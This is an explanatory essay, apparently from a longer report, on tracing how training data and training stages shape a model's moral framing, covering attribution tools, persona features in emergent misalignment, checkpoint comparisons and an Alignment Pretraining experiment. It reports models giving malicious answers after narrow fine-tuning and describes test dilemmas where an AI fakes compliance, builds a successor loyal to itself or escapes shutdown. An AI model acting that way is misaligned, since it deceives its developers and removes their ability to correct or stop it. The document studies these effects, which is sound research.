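When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. But this is a famous film line, so it probably also appears in reviews, forum posts and lists of quotations. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the answer.

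A shared phrase is even weaker evidence about where an attitude came from. A search for "crime of passion" would find newspaper stories that use it as an excuse, but also Level Up's guidelines, which tell journalists to avoid it. A story that excuses a jealous husband in different words wouldn't match at all. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that minor rewording can hide a source. In tests on computer code, renaming variables broke long matches into short, common fragments. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Changing Mark and Anna's names could hide a story's source in the same way.

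### Where the matches to moral reasoning come from

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the OLMoTrace method to 26,382 English answers in which OLMo 2 32B reasoned about moral questions, and to about 7,000 answers in other languages. More than 90 percent of the documents that matched the English answers came from DCLM, a large filtered collection of web pages.

Pretraining also supplied nearly all the matches, mostly because of its size. The table compares the English results with Liu and colleagues' count of the documents in each stage of the model's training.

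| Stage | Share of all training documents | Share of matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 2.8% |

Post-training documents turned up about fifty times as often as their number alone would predict. This may be because, as Farid and colleagues suggest for other languages, post-training data contain step-by-step explanations that resemble the model's answers. The documents may therefore match the way the model explains a judgement without being the source of that judgement.

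Much of the matching text had little moral content. Some repeated the prompt or came from the answer format, and some was just names of ethical theories. The most frequent sources included a textbook chapter on ethical decision-making, an online debate about utilitarianism, and a pastor's blog post comparing abortion with the Holocaust. The blog post matched 8,159 times, but that doesn't show that the model learned the pastor's view of abortion, or any view of it. Farid and colleagues make no causal claim about these pages.

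DCLM supplied 72 to 78 percent of the matches for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish answers, about half for Chinese and 18 percent for Russian. StarCoder, a collection of computer code, contributed much more to the Chinese matches, and midtraining and post-training contributed much more to the Russian ones. The figures for the four languages other than Chinese come from fewer than a thousand answers in total, and the page that matched Russian answers most often did so only nine times. Most matching documents were in the language of the answer. But the ten most frequent pages were mostly in English for every language except Chinese, so some of these answers probably matched English phrases or formatting.

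About 3.1 percent of the tokens in the English answers overlapped with the matching text. Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model generalizes from its training data instead of copying it. The figure is low partly because the method discards all but the most distinctive matches, so it does not show that the other 97 percent was new. A better argument against copying is that correct and incorrect judgements overlapped equally with the training data.

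These were mostly questions about whether an action was permissible, not requests to describe a harm. A similar search on descriptions of partner violence could show which stock phrases the model repeats, but someone would still have to read the matching pages to find out whether they excuse the violence.

### A literary habit that may come from post-training

Matching individual words can still help rule out an explanation. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from different developers to write a story, with no further instructions. Of these stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and professions such as "keeper" and "clockmaker". More than half contained a lighthouse.

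To check whether the models had absorbed a lot of seaside tales, Hamilton and Mimno counted how often the words appear in 2,700 recent novels and in the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Model-written stories | Recent novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
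| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, though still far rarer than in the models' own stories. The share of stories with any of the eleven words also rises through post-training, from 3.0 percent in the example conversations to 8.0 percent in the preferred answers, which the model learns to favour over rejected ones, and 10.9 percent in the data for reinforcement learning, which trains the model using scores for its own answers.

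Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain one of the words, so frequency alone can't explain the habit. Many of the other stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training steers models away from these and towards the few stories that seem safest.

The framing of harm could have a similar origin. If an assistant describes Mark's grip tenderly, the tenderness may seem to come from romance novels when it comes from training that rewarded gentle, inoffensive stories. Removing the novels from the pretraining data might then change the description very little.

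### Finding a direction inside the model

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A particular pattern in these numbers is known as a direction. To find one for romanticized violence, a researcher could reuse the pairs of romantic and plain accounts from the contrast queries. If $h(r_i)$ and $h(s_i)$ are the activations for the romantic and plain accounts in pair *i*, the direction is the average difference:

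$$v=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[h(r_i)-h(s_i)\right]$$

The researcher then runs the model on documents from the corpus and measures how strongly the activations for each one point in this direction. The highest-scoring documents show what kind of text activates it. This method doesn't require gradients, but it doesn't identify which training documents the direction came from, because even a novel published after the model finished training could rank first.

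Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built directions in a similar way for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they compared short scenarios about moral violations with scenarios about breaches of ordinary social norms. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern.

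All five directions distinguished the relevant posts from posts about social norms in each of the seven base models, so the models had learned something about these concerns before post-training. The separation was modest. Even in the model with the clearest results, a relevant post scored higher than a social-norms post about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Post-training strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B but weakened it for all five concerns in Qwen2.5 7B, so findings about one family of models may not apply to another.

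Yu and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to their activations while they ran. Steering changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as predicted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. It shows that a direction affects behaviour, but not which documents produced it.

A direction for care would probably not be enough to study framing. When the team broke the directions into smaller features and read the web passages that activated them, they found that some care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. A police report and a romance novel about Anna could both contain plenty of either, so these features might not distinguish the two genres.

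### Characters that pretraining leaves behind

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for relevant features without choosing a direction in advance. They train this separate network to break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look for features that become more active when the model's behaviour changes.

OpenAI researchers did this to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of GPT-4o's features on 44 prompts before and after such training. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased most and steered the model with each one. They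 then read the documents that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The feature that best controlled the misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Wang and colleagues call the feature a "toxic persona" and suggest that pretraining teaches a model many characters, which later training can make more prominent.

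Another of the ten features is closer to how models frame harm. It responds to fictional narratives that play down the significance of events, and the words most associated with it include "harmless", "casually" and "accident". It was especially active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. This suggests that a model can have an internal feature for something like playing down events, although Wang and colleagues tested its effect on misalignment and not on descriptions of violence.

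Many of the ten features respond to a property of a long passage rather than to particular words, as one would expect of a genre feature. But Wang and colleagues examined documents from public datasets, not from the autoencoder's training data, so the lists don't trace anything to GPT-4o's own corpus.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 persona features in four open models. The top documents were mostly blogs and opinion posts on political or moral topics, along with descriptions of fictional characters from fan sites. They often involved villains, manipulation and domination, but they also included first-person accounts of abuse.

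Filtering a corpus by deleting the documents that most strongly activate a feature could remove accounts of harm along with text that endorses it. For example, a survivor's description of coercive control may activate the same feature as a villain's speech in praise of it.

The team also tested whether the documents could produce the behaviour. Training a model on the 1,000 documents that most activated a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. But when the researchers turned documents into answers to suitable questions, keeping the human wording, training on them rarely made models misaligned without also making them incoherent. Question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same material worked better, making Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers up to 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent for pairs based on random documents.

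The content therefore mattered, but so did either the form or the model-written wording. Vetter and colleagues did not know whether the models had already trained on these documents. They also fine-tuned only finished assistants, so their results don't show what the same documents would do during pretraining.

Some evidence also suggests that a misaligned model does not simply adopt a villain's character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares how models answer a moral questionnaire after training on insecure code with how they answer it while playing eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. Playing a character never produced the same pattern of answers as the training did. Eight characters are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that excuses Mark has adopted a romantic hero's voice.

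### Linking examples to features

Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution tries to connect individual training examples to the features behind a behaviour. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied when Llama 3.2 3B refuses a request. They recorded 75 features on thousands of prompts, along with the log-probability that the model would answer "I can't". They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the second from the first. If $X$ holds the activations of the features and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the weights of the features are

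$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large. Next, they trained the model for one step on a single example and estimated how the weights would change. An example can change them through $X$, by altering how the model represents the prompts, or through $Y$, by altering how likely it is to refuse.

One example was a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. It also strengthened refusal's link to a feature about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened its link to one about copyright. An example about one kind of harm can therefore affect how a model treats other kinds.

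The formula is a rough approximation. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse a harmful request 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. The team also removed examples whose main effects seemed misplaced and retrained the model. Accuracy on 200 prompts rose from 79.5 to 84.0 percent, but the model had scored 85.0 percent before this training. The team did not test the effect of removing random examples.

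For framing, $Y$ could be the preference score between two accounts of Mark's motive, and the features could include jealousy, injury and control. The method might then distinguish examples that make the model represent the grip as less violent from examples that only change how the model explains the grip. This method would be practical for a few hundred fine-tuning examples but not for a pretraining corpus, because each example requires another run through thousands of prompts.

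### Comparing checkpoints to find the stage

Researchers can narrow the search for documents by first finding the training stage in which the model started to favour excuses for Mark. They can do this by applying the same framing measure to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from the end of each stage. The OLMo models suit this method because their developer publishes the checkpoints. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts, uses OLMo 3 checkpoints from pretraining and midtraining, as well as the finished base model and its post-trained versions.

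The preference score is a good first measure because it also works on base models. Every checkpoint should receive identical text. Assistants usually also receive markers that separate the user's message from the reply, so researchers should score the post-trained checkpoints with and without these markers. Otherwise a change in format could look like an effect of training.

The table shows invented scores for two sets of pairs. A higher score means a stronger preference for the romantic account. The walk by the sea controls for romantic style.

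| Checkpoint | Mark and Anna | Walk by the sea |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| After midtraining | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| After training on example conversations | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| After training on preferred answers | 0.45 | 0.33 |

In this case, the example conversations made the model's style more romantic overall but had little effect on the violence. The preferred answers had a large effect on the violence and almost none on the walk. Researchers should repeat the comparison with summaries that the checkpoints write freely.

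Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss the effects of training in between. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that midtraining could give an 8-billion-parameter model more compassionate views about animals, but that post-training for helpfulness then weakened them considerably. Post-training on code preserved them. Someone who tested only the base model before midtraining and the final helpful assistant might have concluded that midtraining did very little.

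A sudden change also doesn't show that the model learned everything about the framing at that stage. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tracked directions for moral content across 25 OLMo 3 checkpoints. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, these directions already resembled their later form, with a similarity of 0.869, where 1 means identical. The direction that controls refusal in the final model, by contrast, took shape in post-training and had little similarity to its forerunner in pretraining. A model might similarly learn to recognize and write excuses for violence in pretraining, and learn when to use them in post-training.

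Model merging and random choices in the analysis can both produce misleading changes between checkpoints. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which compares checkpoints of OLMo 2, notes that the developer made the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base models by merging several midtraining runs. A difference between one run's last checkpoint and the start of post-training may therefore come from the merging. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), an early analysis of OLMo 2 1B showed spikes at regular intervals during pretraining, but they disappeared when the researchers fixed the random seed.

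Once researchers know which training stage introduced a framing, they can choose a practical test. OLMo 2 32B has about 1.7 million post-training documents, compared with 3.1 billion for pretraining. If the excuses for Mark first appear in post-training, researchers can rewrite the suspect examples and repeat that stage from the same base model, using a small fraction of the compute needed to pretrain again.

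## Changing one feature of the writing at a time

Rewriting a suspect document requires knowing which of its features to change. A romance novel tells events in order, names feelings and describes physical detail at length, while a police report uses hedged, procedural language and avoids judgement. If training on novels makes a model write more tenderly about Mark, any of these features could be responsible, and comparing whole genres would not reveal which.

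Brazilek and Dunn separated ten such features in writing about animals. Nobody seems to have done the same for writing about violence between people, so their experiment is the best available guide to which parts of a genre convey a moral stance.

### Ten features, two models

The experiment uses 1,000 constructed pairs of passages, 100 for each of ten features, on topics such as slaughter audits, fishing and laboratory animals. The passages in a pair share a topic and should differ in only one feature. Each passage is one or two sentences long, about 140 characters.

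In one set of examples, a crew member finds an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft. The narrative version has the crew member open the panel, peer inside, spot the animal and start freeing it. The other version lists states: the panel is open, an animal is inside, the extraction is under way. In the pair that varies sensory detail, one version describes cold steel and scraping claws, while in the other the crew member merely "perceived the animal's movement".

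For each feature, Brazilek and Dunn fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages with the feature and another on the 100 without it. They did this with five random seeds on both Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, producing 200 fine-tuned models in total.

The test has 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. For example, both answers to a question about whether octopus farms are acceptable state that octopuses are sentient and suffer, but one concludes that farming them is unethical and the other that consumer demand makes it defensible enough. The overlap between the two answers' animal-welfare vocabulary averages 0.94, where 1 means identical sets of words. The table shows the preference score for the welfare-friendly answer after training with the feature, minus the score after training without it.

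| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | p-value | Mistral 7B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | 0.004 | +0.013 | 0.12 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | <0.001 | +0.073 | 0.049 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | 0.003 | +0.043 | 0.10 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | 0.001 | +0.039 | 0.10 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | 0.003 | +0.029 | 0.02 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | 0.002 | +0.110 | 0.001 |
| Present instead of distant past | +0.069 | <0.001 | +0.069 | 0.005 |
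| First person | +0.003 | 0.60 | no significant effect | |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | 0.001 | −0.072 | 0.004 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | 0.002 | −0.095 | 0.009 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama's score was 0.774, so a typical token in the welfare-friendly answer was about 2.2 times as probable as one in the rival answer. An effect of 0.192 multiplies that ratio by about 1.2.

Brazilek and Dunn group the seven positive features as asserting a position and the two negative ones as withholding it, but their sample passages fit this grouping only loosely. The evaluative passage praises the crew member's "admirable level of competence", and the certainty passage asserts that sensors have "conclusively confirmed" an animal's presence. Neither takes a position on how people should treat animals.

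The models may have learned a manner of speaking rather than a different way of treating animals. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that their welfare-friendly answers use slightly more declarative sentences and the rival answers more concessions. A model trained on firm assertions could therefore favour firm answers, and one trained on hedged text could favour answers with concessions. Reversing the sentence forms in half of the test items would help to show which they learned.

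### Why two earlier methods failed

Brazilek and Dunn first tried MAGIC, the attribution method that works backward through a whole training run. As they enlarged the dataset from 100 pairs to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero. The largest estimates changed sign between versions of the dataset, and the validation scores varied from seed to seed.

They blame the similarity of the paired passages. Suppose that a passage with sensory detail has a true influence of 5.0 and its partner 5.1, and that shuffling the training order moves either score by about 0.5. That noise would hide the difference of 0.1. Averaging over many pairs should have revealed it if the errors were independent, but adding pairs only made the effects smaller.

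This is a warning for any study of framing that relies on attribution. Contrast queries cancel out the shared topic in the query, but the documents may also be nearly alike. Two court reports could describe the same assault in almost the same words and differ only in whether Mark "lost control" or "attacked her". That difference may matter a great deal to a reader and still be too small to show up in the attribution scores.

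The next attempt fine-tuned models on passages with or without each feature, then used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted questions about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary and hedging had strong effects, and the other features had none.

Both effects came from word counts. The passages with moral vocabulary contained words such as "cruelty" and "moral duty", while the passages they were paired with had "protocol" and "contamination risk". A model that has just read "cruelty" many times will predict the word better, regardless of what it has learned about cruelty. When Brazilek and Dunn wrote new pairs for these two features, with most of the animal-welfare vocabulary shared between the two passages, the differences nearly disappeared.

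The same mistake would be easy to make with partner violence. A model trained on leaflets from support services would predict a text about "abuse" better than one trained on romances, because leaflets use the word. It would also be better at predicting a text arguing that people use the word too freely.

The paired answers in the final test avoid this problem, though the training passages in the main experiment kept their differences in wording.

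### From features back to a genre

Vivid narrative prose combines narrative structure with sensory detail. If the effects of these two features simply added, it would score 0.162 − 0.064 = +0.098 on Llama and 0.029 − 0.072 = −0.043 on Mistral, so it would strengthen concern for animals in Llama and weaken it in Mistral. Including emotion words, as most novelists do, would bring the totals to +0.269 on Llama and zero on Mistral.

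Nobody has tested whether the effects add. Sensory detail might weaken a stance when it stands alone but strengthen it inside a story, where the reader knows whose pain the detail describes. The test would need four sets of passages: plain, narrative only, sensory only, and both together. If $S$ is the preference score after training on each set, the effects add when

$$S_{\text{both}}-S_{\text{narrative}}-S_{\text{sensory}}+S_{\text{plain}}=0$$

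A positive result would mean that the two features do more together than their separate effects predict.

"Narrative structure" also has a much narrower meaning in this experiment than it has for books. The narrative passages are strings of verbs in a sentence or two, too short for a character to change her mind, a narrator to deceive herself or a last chapter to reject what the first one admired. The positive effect of narrative structure is therefore weak evidence about what fiction teaches a model, and it is no evidence about whether a model learns the judgment a long book reaches.

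### How much weight the effects can bear

Running ten tests makes it more likely that at least one effect appears by chance. A strict correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which would require a p-value below 0.005. All nine effects on Llama pass. On Mistral, only severe harm and sensory detail clearly pass, and the contrast between present and past falls on the threshold.

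All five seeds used the same training passages, so a low p-value shows only that an effect holds across random training runs. Another 100 passages with the same feature might not produce it.

The certainty and hedging pairs happen to check each other because they test nearly the same contrast with the labels reversed. The certainty pairs compare "conclusively confirmed" with "preliminary", and the hedging pairs compare "may" with "is", so their effects should have opposite signs. On Llama the two results agree, at +0.192 for certainty and −0.142 for hedging. On Mistral they are +0.013 and −0.095, so the effect is close to zero for certainty but clear for hedging.

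Llama scored 0.688 and 0.805 after training on the two sets of assertive passages, and 0.496 and 0.663 after training on the two sets of tentative ones. Scores for sets that share a feature differ by 0.117 and 0.167, differences that are as large as many of the effects in the table. The choice of passages seems to matter about as much as the feature they illustrate.

High starting scores also make the result harder to interpret. Most of the fine-tuned Llama models scored below the original model's 0.774, whichever passages they had trained on. Emotion words have an effect of +0.171 because passages with them lowered the score less (to 0.656) than passages without them (to 0.485). This positive effect therefore doesn't show that the emotional passages taught the model concern.

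Mistral's score mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting value of 0.594. Passages with moral vocabulary raised it to 0.753, the largest rise of all. But moral vocabulary accounts for only 0.073 of that rise, so the paired procedural passages, which were about protocols and contamination, must have raised the score to about 0.680, more than half of the total rise.

Each training set is about 14,000 characters, roughly the length of a long newspaper article, and the models were trained on it after pretraining. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of mixed genres, in which no single feature appears in isolation. Brazilek and Dunn leave open whether the same features matter at that scale. The negative effect of sensory detail would be the safest result to apply to the framing of harm because it is similar in size on both models, but even that result rests on one set of 100 pairs.

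### Facts, positions and Wikipedia

In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied real documents instead of constructed pairs, asking whether a set of Wikipedia edits influences what a model predicts. The edits were made by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that has made 125 edits to 115 articles, adding sourced material on animal welfare to pages about companies, politicians and other subjects.

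The first test used TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B, with 36 edited sections and 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, such as a supermarket's policy on it, edited sections made up 68.0 percent of the top five results, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For general questions about the same companies and people, they made up 51.7 percent.

Brazilek and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 random pieces of Wikipedia and applied MAGIC. With all five seeds, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions were edited sections. MAGIC worked because the two groups of documents were about entirely different subjects, but this also makes the result less informative. Text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text about animal welfare, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the volunteers'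 way of presenting the subject from the effect of the subject itself. The researchers identify this as a gap for later work.

The edits that most consistently ranked high contained concrete, dated facts, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Politicians' brief statements of position ranked low. This doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to assert rather than describe, because the two studies measured different outcomes. A date and a named commitment help a model predict text about a supermarket's policy, while the paired answers test which conclusion the model favors. The studies also use "concrete" differently, with one referring to physical details such as the feel of cold steel and the other to specifics such as the terms of a pledge.

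In a final experiment, training on the edits cut perplexity on animal-welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4. The abstract calls this text held-out, but the methods describe testing the model on the sections it had trained on, so some of the improvement may be memorization. Perplexity also doesn't measure stance, as the vocabulary problem showed.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already shaped the leading commercial models, because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. They estimate that the effect is only two to five times smaller at the scale of those models. They calculated this by comparing a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with one of a trillion, but they measured the effects by fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them edits. The edits are a tiny fraction of a real corpus, and the estimate does not account for that difference.

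Brazilek and several co-workers belong to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small group that wants models to show more concern for animals, and Gnauck belongs to the volunteer group whose edits the study assesses. These affiliations don't mean the measurements are wrong, but outside replication would be more useful than usual.

### What later training can undo

A feature that shifts a base model may have no effect on the finished assistant. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, from the same research group, the model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic documents scored 60.2 percent on 30 English questions about animals. It scored 35.7 percent after training on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and 65.2 percent after training on 5,000 examples of coding.

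Reinforcement learning lowered the score more, and with fewer examples, to 15.4 percent with helpfulness data and 30.3 percent with coding data. Coding data therefore preserved the stance only in the other form of training.

One example illustrates this kind of loss. A farmer asks how to control several hundred wild horses and mentions culling them. The model trained on helpfulness recommends culling and fencing, explains the permits and gives a price per head. The model trained on coding also describes culling as possibly the most effective option, but it mentions the difficulty of killing the horses humanely and suggests fertility control. Only the second answer treats the horses' deaths as something to weigh. A similar change could leave a model able to condemn Mark when asked for a verdict but inclined to omit the broken wrist from a helpful summary.

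The helpfulness data may have made the model worse in general. The model trained on it scored 22 percent on control questions, compared with 56 percent before this training and 78 percent after training on code instead. Without a third kind of training data, the comparison also can't show whether helpfulness data is unusually harmful or coding data is unusually harmless. The evidence that general moral reasoning suffers too is inconsistent. On the same 67 English questions, the gap between the helpfulness and coding models was 25.5 percentage points in one run and 2.8 in another.

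By contrast, *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports that agents (models that take actions with software tools) trained to avoid harmful actions kept that training through later training for helpfulness. Avoiding a harmful action may be a more durable habit than raising a concern the user has not mentioned. If so, the framing of harm is probably among the habits more easily lost, because telling a woman who wants help with an apology that her boyfriend is controlling means raising such a concern.

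The form of the training text also seems to matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that a model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40 percent for an equivalent model trained on instructions and answers. They also report that the effect of the documents survived later fine-tuning better. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites a finding that examples which explain why a response is right work better than examples that only show the response.

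A literary source can affect a model's moral tone less than the training signal does. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, with an automated judge rewarding the better argument. The dilemmas came from classic literature in one version and were synthetic in another. Most of the change in the model's moral tone appeared in both versions, so it came from the judge's preferences and not from nineteenth-century prose. The literary dilemmas reliably changed only how direct the answers were. Training also made the model's verdicts more consistent, but it made the model more likely to accept the way users framed their own conflicts.

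### How stories persuade people, and what they do to a model

Brazilek and Dunn cite research on human readers by Green and Brock and by Braddock and Dillard, according to which absorption in a concrete story changes attitudes more than direct argument does. They describe their own results as a partial inversion of this.

The inversion is limited to sensory detail. Narrative structure strengthened the welfare stance in both models, as the human research would suggest. A text of 140 characters is also too short for any reader to become absorbed in. A fair comparison would give people and models in training the same long stories and arguments, then test both groups on the same questions.

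We still have reason to expect models to differ from human readers. A person reading about Anna at the door can imagine being in her place and draw on a lifetime of other knowledge. A model in pretraining only has to predict the next word, so it may have to learn that Mark is wrong from reviews of the book, or from other novels in which someone is held to account after a similar scene.

A story in the prompt can also influence a model, without any training. In *Bad company corrupts good morals*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten models violent or otherwise negative stories, then asked them standard multiple-choice questions about moral situations. After 100 first-person accounts of extreme violence, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 60 to 49 percent and Mistral 7B's from 53 to 39 percent. The accuracy of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model barely changed.

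In their reasoning, many models also began to justify questionable acts by circumstances or by how the world really works, which is close to minimizing. First-person stories had a larger effect than third-person versions of the same events, but first-person passages made no difference when Brazilek and Dunn used them for training. In a prompt, "I" may lead the model to take on the speaker's role and stay in it.

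Yu, Ma and colleagues compared the stories with no story. A long, cheerful and irrelevant text might also have lowered the scores, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of negative content. The models they tested are also old. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) included a neutral text as a control. They asked models to choose for a character who, for example, has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. Each prompt first described an unrelated good, neutral or bad deed from the character's past. Good and bad deeds changed the probabilities of the choices compared with neutral ones, and more intense deeds had different effects from mild ones.

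In the earlier equation, a grim story in the prompt raises the probability of grim genres but doesn't change how each genre typically frames harm, so these experiments reveal little about a model's defaults.

### Separating the feature from the stance

The largest gap in the experiment on features, and the easiest to fill, is that none of the sample passages argues against animal welfare. The results therefore don't show whether certainty makes a model more compassionate or strengthens whatever stance the text already has.

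For violence between partners, the distinction is essential, because confident and emotional writing appears on both sides. A researcher could write each passage in four versions, with a firm and a hedged condemnation of Mark and a firm and a hedged excuse for him:

| | Condemns Mark | Excuses Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | "Mark chose to hurt her." | "Mark was driven to it." |
| Hedged | "Mark may have chosen to hurt her." | "Mark may have been driven to it." |

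If certainty only strengthens what a text already says, a firm excuse should do more harm than a hedged one, and a police officer's cautious wording would weaken excuses as well as accusations. If firm wording favours condemnation in both excuses and accusations, the test is probably measuring style.

Moral vocabulary and emotion words need the same treatment. A writer can use moral vocabulary to call Mark's violence wrong or to call his jealousy a husband's right, and can use "frightened" to describe Anna at the door or Mark at the thought of losing her.

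## Stories about dangerous AI: the closest controlled test

Researchers have tested how portrayals of AI in training data affect models, though nobody seems to have pretrained models on different portrayals of partner violence and compared the results. The web is full of novels about machines that turn on their makers, news stories about alarming experiments and papers on how an AI might deceive people. After training on such text, a model given the prompt "You are an AI assistant" might predict that an AI assistant would lie, and then lie. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means a tendency to act against what developers and users want.

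Prompts may evoke characters much as they evoke genres, so the words "AI assistant" may lead a model to act like the AIs in its pretraining data. If so, changing how that data portrays AI should change how the model behaves.

### Four versions of one corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The four corpora differed in their text about AI:

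- The ordinary corpus kept whatever the web happened to contain.
- The filtered corpus left out documents about AI in general, and documents with negative mentions of intelligent machines and other non-human minds, such as the murderous film computer HAL 9000.
- The negative corpus was the ordinary one plus synthetic documents in which an AI misbehaves, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens.
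- The positive corpus was the ordinary one plus the same amount of synthetic text in which an AI behaves well.

The filter was a list of blocked terms that removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of other documents. A share that large must include a lot besides science fiction.

To measure behavior, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma for an AI and two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or pretend to comply and make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned action always has some advantage for the AI, such as more power or escape from shutdown.

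The synthetic documents were based on 2,671 of these questions, which Claude had written from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good action and about as many in which it takes the bad one, with its reasons for avoiding the alternative. The documents were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether an effect carried over to new dilemmas.

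### What the models chose

The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns show the same models after post-training, with a prompt that describes the model as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Corpus | Main questions, base model | Held-out questions, base model | Main questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
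| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Negative documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Positive documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

The positive documents had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the held-out questions. Filtering also helped. The negative documents raised the base model's rate of misaligned choices only from 45 to 51 percent on the main questions and made no difference on the held-out ones.

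A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 percent may reflect a poor understanding of the questions as much as a tendency to choose misaligned actions. The team asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always picks the first answer also scores 50 percent. The model trained on the ordinary corpus had the strongest bias towards one position. If it answered a fifth of the questions by position alone and otherwise chose like the filtered model, it would score 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.31, or 35 percent. The bias was no larger than this for most prompts, so it would explain about four of the 14 points between the two models. Text about AI probably accounts for much of the rest.

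The timing of the documents mattered. In another version of the experiment, Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of synthetic documents at the end of base-model training, less than a tenth of the original amount. Negative documents raised misaligned choices to 73.5 percent on the main questions and 67.9 percent on the held-out ones, while positive documents lowered them to below 1 percent on both. Negative documents can therefore push misaligned choices well above chance, at least when the model has just trained on them. Ordinary science fiction is spread throughout pretraining, so it more closely resembles the version where negative documents did little.

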